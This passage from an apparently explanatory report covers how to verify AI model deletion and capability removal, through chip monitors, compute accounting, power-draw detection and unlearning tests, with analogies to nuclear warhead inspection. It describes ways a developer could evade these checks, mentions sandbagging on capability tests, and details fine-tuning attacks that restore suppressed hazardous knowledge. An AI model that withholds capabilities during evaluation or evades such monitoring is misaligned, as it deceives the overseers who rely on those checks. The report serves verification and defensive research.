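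The inequality is less reassuring for deletion than for everyday rule-breaking. A state that secretly kept the only copy of a very powerful model might gain a great deal, and Syria showed that a government may suffer little when inspectors report a violation. Cankaya also acknowledges that a cheat could practise attacks in secret on a replica of the equipment and use only those that worked reliably.

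Deletion creates two further difficulties, because Cankaya designed the system mainly to monitor models that stay in use. First, nobody can re-run a model's past work after its weights are destroyed. The verifier would have to finish its audits before the deletion, then make sure that the audit room's copy was destroyed too. Second, the developer stores the traffic to answer the verifier's questions, and this archive includes the model's answers, which the developer could use for distillation. A deletion agreement would have to cover the archive too, even though destroying it rules out later audits.

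Most of the system has yet to be built. Cankaya wants states to be able to install it within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. He believes off-the-shelf components would suffice in principle. But nobody has yet built the hard-wired filter he wants for removing hidden signals from network traffic, and it is unclear whether simple optical taps will work on the fastest links. He also does not settle how the two sides would install the system securely.

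### Six layers of checks

Cankaya's proposal relies heavily on network taps and guards. Baker and colleagues instead propose six largely independent layers, each meant to provide evidence of compliance even if the others fail.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each job | Serious security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
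| Network taps | Comparison of traffic with declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check on the total amount of work | Could be added to existing chips, with technical problems still unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
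| National intelligence | Information gathered without the other side's help | Well established, with uncertain results |

They expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. The first layer could also be the most expensive to fix. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

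Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will look for the weakest part of a verification scheme. If the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of detecting secret work in known data centres but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a rational cheat will build a hidden one, and the effective chance of detection is 20 per cent. Adding layers of verification therefore helps only if they cover the weakest part.

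Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for large-scale computing, but they think two of its layers, chip features and network taps, might also cover small uses of a model. These layers might show that a model has stayed contained if every copy is encrypted and only other monitored chips can decrypt it. Power meters probably can't do this, because the power used by a small job falls within their margin of error.

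### Secure processors attached to AI chips

A third proposal would add a second processor, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip. It comes from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. The guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip's work and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would reveal tampering or, in a stronger version, respond to it by permanently disabling the chip. Outsiders could inspect the design, and the rules could change only with the approval of parties named in advance.

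In the stronger version, the guarantee processor could also block a deleted model from running. It would need a list of approved models rather than the deleted model's hash, so that it also blocks slightly altered copies. Those copies might still run on older chips without a guarantee processor.

Older chips would remain a problem for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the feature into the leading designs, and that earlier chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI development. The whole changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If one had started when the report came out in April 2025, the changeover would finish between late 2028 and early 2033. Even then, an older chip that is too slow to train a leading model could still run a stolen one.

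Attaching the processors to existing chips would be faster. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one such version in less than two years, although they expected most of the verification methods they surveyed to need years of research. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished the huge data centres they were planning. They suggested that developers might tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent ordinarily, and 20 per cent if governments strongly backed the scheme.

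### Counting chip-hours

After a deletion, a verifier may want to know whether the developer is secretly using the model or training a replacement. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the work the developer declares with the total its chips could have done. This resembles the material accounting that inspectors used in Iraq and South Africa. It has a big advantage over counting copies of a file because the amount of work a chip can do in a day is limited.

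Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 10,000 chips and the verifier reviews 30 days:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days | 7,200,000 |
| Answering customers | − 4,700,000 |
| Declared training | − 1,600,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | − 700,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **200,000** |

To judge the gap, the verifier has to convert it into computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use for their customers:

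computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, the figure used earlier for the Sanders bill. The verifier can then compare the gap with what a developer might want to do in secret:

- Retraining a large model from scratch, at 10²⁵ operations: about 6,900,000 chip-hours
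- Training a 30-billion-weight student on the deleted model's stored answers: 125,000 chip-hours
- Running the compressed Kimi K3 on eight chips all month: 5,760 chip-hours

The gap is too small to fully retrain the large model but large enough to train the student. The eight chips are less than a tenth of a per cent of the total, so no realistic audit of this data centre would notice them. A developer that could hide 200,000 chip-hours every month would accumulate enough to retrain the large model in about 35 months, so the verifier should carry the unexplained hours forward instead of starting again each month.

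The verifier also needs to check the entries in the balance. If the developer reported that the declared training job ran at 30 per cent utilisation when it ran at 40 per cent, the job needed only 1.2 million of the 1.6 million chip-hours declared, and the developer could use the other 400,000 without leaving a gap in the balance. The verifier could re-run part of the job to see how fast it can go. Where the developer rents its chips, the verifier can also compare the declared jobs with the hours the cloud company billed.

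### Measuring electricity

Measuring electricity use is another check that doesn't depend on the developer's records. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training or answering requests, then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work, which was everything except training. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training periods, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

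The method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly runs some training during the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal and can later miss it without any sign of error. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording.

Detecting that training is under way is easier than measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden computation that power readings could fail to rule out. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they put it at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, so power readings alone rule out almost nothing. An operator who carefully matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent of capacity. With the strictest extra conditions, including re-running the declared work, the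 figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

In the example above, 5.9 per cent of capacity is about 425,000 chip-hours a month, enough to train the student model three times.

Large training runs are hard to disguise because thousands of chips working in step make a building's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs on simulated data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Of the eight disguises they tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same quality. A verifier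 with a simple power meter would therefore have a good chance of noticing if a developer retrained a deleted model from scratch in a known data centre.

### Chips and copies outside the system

All of these checks apply only to chips that the verifier knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that an agreement would bring large computing clusters under monitoring, but that cheats might have small secret data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a device for tapping a cluster's traffic, excludes undeclared computing power from its scope. Although a small secret site would be poorly suited to retraining a leading model, it would be adequate for running one.

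Compute accounting and power meters also cannot detect a copy that is stored offline and unused. Only the earlier records can provide evidence that no such copy exists, by showing that the weights never left the monitored machines in readable form. Later monitoring cannot fill a gap in those records, even a gap of one afternoon.

That makes it difficult to bring an existing model into the system. The developer could encrypt the weights today and start logging every use of the key, but under NIST's conditions it would also have to wipe every disk that had held them unencrypted. The verifier would again need a complete list of those disks from the developer.

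## Testing whether a capability was removed or only hidden

A developer that promises to remove a dangerous ability keeps the model, so a verifier can test it. Most of the research concerns hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security in language models. Researchers can usually make a model answer questions on these subjects badly while still answering others well. In most experiments, though, a little retraining brings the correct answers back, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

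### How unlearning works and how researchers score it

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set covers what it should keep, such as ordinary web pages. The developer then trains the model further to worsen its performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set.

The simplest method, gradient difference, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. Gradient difference instead minimises

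− (loss on the forget set) + *α* × (loss on the retain set)

A larger *α* protects the model's other abilities better but removes less. Another common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a text. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a random direction, while harmless text produces much the same activations as before.

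Researchers usually measure the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark from 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026). Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 per cent. Researchers also check that the model still does well on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects.

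Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, combine the two kinds of result in one score:

(fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

A perfect method scores 1 and an unaltered model scores 0. Representation rerouting (also known as circuit breaking), one of the methods tested, cut a model's accuracy on the biology questions from 0.70 to 0.26, while its general ability fell by about 0.01. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or about 0.96. Gradient difference lowered accuracy to exactly 0.25 but scored only 0.17, because the model could hardly write fluent text afterwards.

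WMDP is a rough measure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The questions also cover facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones, so neither a high nor a low score shows whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

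### Three explanations for a low score

Suppose a developer reports that its model's score on the WMDP benchmark has fallen from 70 per cent to 26 per cent. The knowledge may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but suppressed, so that ordinary questions no longer bring it out. Or the model, or the service around it, may be withholding answers during the test that it would give at other times, which researchers call sandbagging.

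A score can fall to chance without any change to the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes software that redirects a model's activations while the model runs. The software lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the computer-security questions from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent and barely changed its MMLU score. Anyone who copied the weight files and ran them without the software would have the original model. This may be a reasonable safeguard for a company that only offers its model as a service, but it would not satisfy an order to remove the knowledge.

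Better prompts can sometimes expose suppressed knowledge. *REBEL* (2026) used an automated search for prompts to get correct answers from models that had scored near chance on 100 of the biology questions, with success rates of up to 93 per cent. A search that can try many prompts on one four-option question will sometimes find the right answer by luck, so the models may have kept less knowledge than these rates suggest. Still, a regulator who looked only at the original scores would have passed these models.

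Black-box probing, which uses only questions and answers, can prove that an ability is present but not that it is absent, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Che and colleagues note that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

A relearning test gets around this by changing the model. The tester retrains it briefly on the forbidden subject and sees whether the ability returns faster than the model could have learned it from scratch. It is hard to tell whether the retraining uncovered a hidden ability or taught it again. If a model answers a question correctly after the tester has trained it on the answer, it may have learned the fact from that training.

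Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a neat way to separate them:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, which came to 628 in their experiments.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

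Knowing the date of a treaty doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated earthquake. If the model gets the 157 facts right after retraining on only the other 628, it must have had them all along, and the retraining only undid a general tendency not to answer.

They report the result as a recovery rate, which is the altered model's accuracy on the 157 facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that an eight-billion-parameter model had learned in its main training, the rate was at least 88 per cent for all three unlearning methods they tried. This measure slightly overstates the recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean the altered model scored about 62 per cent. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected by chance from both scores would lower the recovery rate to about 81 per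 cent.

To check that the method doesn't itself teach the answers, Deeb and Roger assigned random birthdays to invented people and took a model that had never seen any of them. They retrained it on some of the birthdays, and its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2 per cent. They also built a model that they knew was hiding birthdays, by storing the birthdays in one half of the network and training only the other half to conceal them. Retraining raised that model's accuracy from 35 to 83 per cent.

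Unlearning worked better when the researchers had first taught the model the birthdays in a short extra round of training. Two of the three methods then kept recovery rates below 35 per cent. Facts added late may be stored less deeply and so be easier to remove. A developer that demonstrated its method on such facts would overstate how well it works, so a verifier should test knowledge from the model's main training.

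Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test could miss facts that are each hidden in a separate part of the network. They also acknowledge that it needs facts that don't overlap, which rules out most skills. This is a serious limitation for hacking, because training a model on some programming tasks improves it at others, whether or not it had learned them before.

### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to the same eight-billion-parameter model, saved several versions from each, and attacked the resulting 65 models in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, while the other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. For the best version from each of four methods, the table gives accuracy on the biology questions and a score for the quality of the model's written answers.

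| | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Writing quality (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning recovered nearly all the accuracy that representation rerouting had removed, although the method appears to work very well in the first two columns. A regulator who tried only the five kinds of adversarial prompt would have seen accuracy rise by two points and might well have approved the model. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 updates to the weights or more than 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single update raised accuracy by over 25 points. The one method that resisted fine-tuning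 had damaged the model so badly that it could barely write.

Tampering tests are also useful for models that the public can only prompt. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, which most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning a model therefore gives a verifier a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract, though not a guaranteed upper limit.

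Newer work has not overturned these findings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some designed to resist retraining, and found that none prevented it once the attacker tried enough learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A model that seems to resist retraining at one learning rate may relearn the capability at another, so a verifier has to try many. The experiment retrained models on 1,020 biology questions and tested them on 255 others from the same benchmark. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP because different questions rely on the same facts, so some of the recovery here may have been new learning from the retraining questions.

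Another recent approach looks at what unlearning did to the weights. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, calculate how sensitive a model's loss on a given subject is to each weight, using the average squared gradient *F*, and compare the values before and after unlearning:

shift = ‖*F*(before) − *F*(after)‖ ÷ ‖*F*(before)‖ × 100%

On one eight-billion-parameter model, RMU produced a shift of about 7 per cent for hazardous material in biology and computer security, 6 per cent for harmless material in the same fields and 0.2 per cent for general text. Three other methods produced shifts of less than 1 per cent in all three categories. A verifier could treat shifts that small as a warning that the developer's procedure had hardly changed the model. A large shift shows that something changed, but not that the knowledge was removed.

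Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods on four models. The largest has 32 billion weights, and they lacked the resources to run the full set of benchmarks on it. Leading models are far larger, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to them. Removing knowledge from a more capable model may be harder, since the model could infer some of the missing facts from related ones that were left in.

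### Models that never learned the material

Developers can instead keep hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some of them on filtered data. Their filter first searched each document for terms drawn from a collection of papers on biological threats, and kept the more than 90 per cent of documents that contained fewer than two such terms. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the rest. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the rest and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well on general tests as the one trained on unfiltered data.

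The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training updates on about 305 million tokens of relevant papers. They report that this is more than ten times as much retraining as the best unlearning methods had withstood. The filtered models still performed much worse than the unfiltered one. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text with no biology in it quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

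In absolute terms, it isn't much. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, the attack took

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is about one part in 1,800 of the model's original training. It ran for 17 hours on two chips. MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone to spend 10²³ operations on modifying an existing model, which is more than 7,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage a hundred updates can probably manage thousands. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

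Filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers placed the relevant scientific abstract before each question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. A model with a search engine may therefore regain part of an ability without any change to its weights. If the information is that easy to find, though, the user could look it up without the model.

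Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked less well for tendencies such as writing abusive text, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering could help a developer comply with a ban on models that can design biological weapons, but would do little about the ability to deceive humans, another trait on the Sanders bill's list.

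If a developer filters harmful content out of its training data, a verifier can check the data instead of the weights. The verifier could run an agreed filter over the logged data and count the harmful content that the developer missed, which is far easier than searching a trillion weights for knowledge of virology. But the developer has to allow this, and developers have published little about their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they had checked the results. A developer that already has an unfiltered model would also have to train a new one on filtered data and destroy the old one.

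### Copying an altered model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide the clearest evidence that a model's answers can't show whether it has lost a capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second on English alone. They then trained the first to imitate the second until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages, so a tester who could only ask questions could not have told them apart. But when they retrained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster.

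They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. This suggested a way to make unlearning last, which is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then use distillation to copy the altered model's behaviour into a fresh network. The fresh network learns the behaviour the altered model shows, but not the capabilities it still has and doesn't show. The verifier therefore has to know that the fresh network was distilled from the altered model and not the original.

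Training a fresh network is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version that damages the altered model partway and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × altered weights + *αβ* × random noise

At *α* = 0 the network is unchanged, and when *α* and *β* are both 1 it is completely random. Higher values of *α* made the removal more durable, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent as much computation.

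Those results come from experiments with Korean and arithmetic. On WMDP, with a two-billion-parameter model, the method again slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score dropped by nearly 5 per cent on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general performance. The researchers suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used an amount of text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the model's original training data. A large developer could use far more. The method is promising but unproven for the models that regulators worry about until a large developer tries it and lets outsiders test the result.

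### What access each test needs

| Test | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and adversarial prompts | Questions only | That the ability is still there |
| Relearning test | Fine-tuning, then questions | That the knowledge was suppressed or withheld |
| Comparing activations | Running copies of the model from before and after | That internal processing has or hasn't changed |
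| Removing weights, disturbing activations, measuring sensitivity | Full weights | Hidden knowledge, or an alteration that did almost nothing |

Some developers let customers fine-tune their models through an online service, and a verifier could run a simple relearning test that way. But the developer would control the learning rate, might reject hazardous training text and could decide which model it actually fine-tuned. The rejection of hazardous text is the easiest of these problems to work around, because harmless text is sometimes enough to undo an unlearning method, as it was with circuit breaking. A verifier that expects the developer to resist needs the weights, or at least a copy in a sealed environment where it can choose its own tests.

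If a relearning test restores the forbidden ability, it also leaves the tester with a dangerous working copy of the model, which the tester has to destroy.

### Proving that a model no longer depends on someone's data

A developer may promise to remove the influence of certain data rather than an ability. For instance, a developer facing an order like Everalbum's might prefer to keep the model and remove the influence of the photos. *Exact* unlearning means retraining the model without the data, and *approximate* unlearning means adjusting the existing weights to resemble what retraining would have produced.

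Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove either from the final weights. Training moves the weights in small steps, each based on the average of the corrections that a batch of examples calls for:

new weights = old weights − *η* × (average correction for the batch)

where *η* is the learning rate. Different examples can have the same average. Corrections of 1 and 5 average 3, and so do corrections of 2 and 4. A real model has a correction for every weight, so an exact match is much less likely, but Thudi and colleagues show that standard models and datasets allow matches close enough to pass for ordinary rounding error. The same weights can therefore come from training with a person's photo or without it. It follows that weights can't be "free of" the photo in any sense that an inspector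 could read off from them. Even a record of the training steps can't formally prove that the photo was absent. All that a developer can usefully claim, in their view, is that it ran a particular procedure, one designed so that outsiders can audit it.

The argument is strongest where a legal requirement depends on a model's training history, as it did in the Everalbum order. That history matters less for a dangerous capability, because if no realistic amount of retraining would make a model able to help with a pathogen, it makes little difference which papers it was trained on.

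An auditor can at least test whether a procedure works. Researchers call unlearning certified if it comes with a mathematical guarantee that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. In the simplest version, for any outcome *S* that an observer might check,

Pr(unlearned model gives *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr(retrained model gives *S*),

and the same with the two models swapped. At *ε* = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11 per cent likelier with one model than with the other. At *ε* = 50 the permitted factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which is no guarantee at all.

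*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) measures how large *ε* must be. The auditor trains a model many times, each time including a random half of certain batches of data and then applying the unlearning procedure to them. The auditor then guesses from each finished model which batches were included. If unlearning worked, the guesses should be no better than chance, and the more often they are right, the larger *ε* must be. For methods with a mathematical guarantee, the audit gave very small values, consistent with the guarantee. For common methods without one, including fine-tuning on the remaining data, it often showed that *ε* was above 50.

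This kind of audit can expose a bad procedure, but passing it doesn't prove that a procedure works, because a cleverer auditor might guess better. It also requires many complete training runs, which is feasible for the small image and text models in the study but not for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Because the audit tests the procedure in general, a verifier would still need reliable records, such as a hash-chained log sent out during training, to know that a developer ran it on the model in question. If the developer later claimed to have retrained the model, but the new run passed through checkpoints identical to the old ones, the verifier would know that something was wrong.

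*Towards Reliable Forgetting* sorts the existing checks on data unlearning into behavioural ones, which use a model's answers, and parametric ones, which use its weights or quantities derived from them. It compares them on seven criteria, including accuracy, access, cost and whether somebody has to plant special data in advance. A model can pass one check and fail another, so a developer could report only the favourable result. The survey also warns that dishonest developers can exploit weaknesses in the checks to keep the data's influence and still pass. The verifier can easily prevent selective reporting by choosing the checks before the developer starts, but there may be no easy way to stop a developer from exploiting their weaknesses.

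In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) submitted image-recognition models whose original internal processing they had left intact. Three checks based on the models' answers accepted about 97 per cent of the false claims that these models had forgotten certain images. The researchers then built a check that compares the activations of the original and altered models on those images. For each image, it tests whether the image activates different units, whether its internal representation has moved, whether different images are now closest to it, and whether it fits its category less well. The check requires at least two of these changes to be clearly larger than for similar images that the model was supposed to remember.

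This check was right 98.9 per cent of the time when the developer had to remove a whole category, such as every image of one person, and 94.9 per cent of the time for individual images. It rejected more than 99 per cent of the false claims of removal, but Zhou and colleagues had designed those claims to fool checks of a model's answers. They argue that fooling the internal check would take far more resources. That is plausible, but a developer who knew about the check would at least try to fool it.

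The check also often accepted incomplete removal. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the intended images, the result still passed 84 per cent of the time for whole categories and 65 per cent for individual images. The check has been demonstrated only on image classifiers, and it relies on the system reporting the activations accurately. It also needs the original model, so if the developer has promised to destroy that model, the verifier has to finish the comparison first.

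### A standard for reporting removal

"Accuracy fell to 26 per cent" is close to worthless as evidence that an ability is gone. A developer should instead report how much retraining the altered model withstood, compared with a model that never had the knowledge. The comparison can be a single ratio:

relative effort = (operations the altered model needs to reach a target score) ÷ (operations the reference model needs)

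A ratio near 1 means that restoring the ability is about as hard as teaching it from scratch, while a ratio near 0 means that the ability was only hidden. Suppose, with invented figures, that an altered model needs 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to get back to 50 per cent on the biology questions and the reference model needs 4 × 10¹⁹ to reach the same score. The relative effort is 0.005, so the developer has removed almost nothing, even if both models scored 25 per cent at the start. A ratio of 1 is equivalent to meeting the IAEA's test for South Africa's bomb parts.

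The reference model also provides a standard for what counts as fast relearning, which Deeb and Roger identified as missing when relearning time is measured. This makes the test usable for skills such as hacking, where retraining always teaches something, because the reference model learns from the same retraining.

A report in this form would need to include:

- hashes of the altered model, the original and the reference model, so that a verifier can match the tested file to the one in service;
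- both models' scores before retraining and at several points during it, on questions that the verifier kept secret;
- the text used for retraining, every method and learning rate tried, and the best result from any of them;
- the relative effort with its margin of error or, if a model never reached the target, the largest amount of retraining it withstood;
- a second set of scores with the relevant documents supplied alongside the questions.

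The verifier should choose the attacks, or hire someone who wants to recover the capability, because a developer testing its own model has a strong incentive to stop at the first learning rate that fails to recover it.

A reference model is hard to get, because a developer that could afford to train a full-sized model on filtered data would have little reason to alter the old one. A developer could instead train two small models, one with the hazardous data and one without, apply its unlearning method to the first, and compare the effort needed to train the capability into each. This tests the method, not the full-sized model, and a method that works at seven billion parameters might fail at a trillion. If a developer had held back the hazardous data until the last phase of training, a checkpoint from just before that phase would be a better reference. Few developers are likely to have done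 this by chance, but a regulator could ask for it in future models.

The ratio should always appear next to the absolute figures. If the reference model can be taught the subject in 17 hours on two chips, an altered model with a perfect score of 1 can be taught it in the same time. The developer would have kept its promise to remove the knowledge, but the removal would protect the public for less than a day.

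## Evaluating a model the inspector may not see

The most revealing tests of a removal claim require access to the model's weights, which few developers will give to an outsider. The tester must also keep the test questions secret, because a developer that saw them beforehand could train its model to pass. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. When a state dismantles a warhead, they need to confirm that the warhead is real, but the state can't let them learn how it works.

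### Warheads and information barriers

The INF Treaty avoided this problem by letting each side remove its warheads before destroying the missiles. Britain and Norway began working on it in 2007, in what Hoibraten (2011) calls the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They could not rely on trust alone, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons and Norway from accepting such help.

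The British and Norwegian teams began with a single imaginary warhead, which they considered the easiest case. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, so the exercise put no British secrets at risk. In December 2008, according to the UK government, the two teams negotiated what the inspectors could do and toured the facilities. In June 2009 the inspectors followed the "warhead" through its dismantlement. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) describes a third, narrower exercise in the UK in December 2010.

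Inspectors can recognise plutonium by its gamma rays, but a full set of readings would reveal details of the design. The two countries therefore worked on an information barrier, a sealed box between the detector and the inspector. It processes the readings and shows only an agreed output, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

Some barriers check for general properties of a warhead, such as a minimum amount of weapons-grade plutonium, so a lump of plutonium in a steel can might pass. Template matching is stricter because the barrier compares the object's readings with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. But inspectors then need a genuine warhead to make the recording, and somebody has to guard the recording because it is secret.

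The weak point is the box, which might show a green light for anything if the host built it, or secretly store the readings if the inspectors did. The two sides can design the box together, make several, and let the inspectors choose one at random for the test and take another apart. But the host won't let a box leave once it has measured a warhead, so the inspectors can never fully examine the one they used. In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) built a detector around a 1970s processor, reasoning that nobody making chips then could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection.

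Later exercises involved more countries but left the question open. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports that a partnership of 25 countries held practical dismantlement exercises in 2019 and again a few years later. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants in an earlier tabletop exercise concluded that information barriers and inspection procedures should make monitored dismantlement possible, though tough challenges remain. These exercises tested procedures under friendly conditions, so they don't show that a rival state would agree to present a real warhead for inspection.

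### A measurement that never contains the secret

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that doesn't need a trusted processor. The host fires neutrons at the object, and an array of detectors behind it counts how many pass through. These counts alone would give a rough picture of the object's interior, so the host secretly preloads each detector with an agreed total minus the count a genuine warhead would produce.

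Suppose, with invented figures, that the agreed total is 1,000:

| Detector | Loaded beforehand | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a dense part | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Behind a lighter part | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, every detector shows a total of about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. The inspector can identify the fake from the first detector, because its total differs from 1,000 by more than random variation would explain, which is only about 32 counts either way. The host must also randomly vary the preloaded counts so that the variation in the totals reveals nothing about the design.

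A dishonest host could choose preloads that suit the fake. It therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide by lot which set to use on a warhead they know to be genuine and which on the object they are checking. A host with a fake has to guess the outcome. It survives one round with a probability of a half and ten rounds with a probability of

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a working version, described in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics to record the counts. The system could distinguish different arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. The experiment used no nuclear material, and the method still requires one warhead that everyone accepts as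 real.

A verifier can already do the equivalent of template matching on two files of weights by comparing their hashes. But a hash can't show what a model is able to do, so somebody has to run the model to find out.

### A sealed test of a Google model

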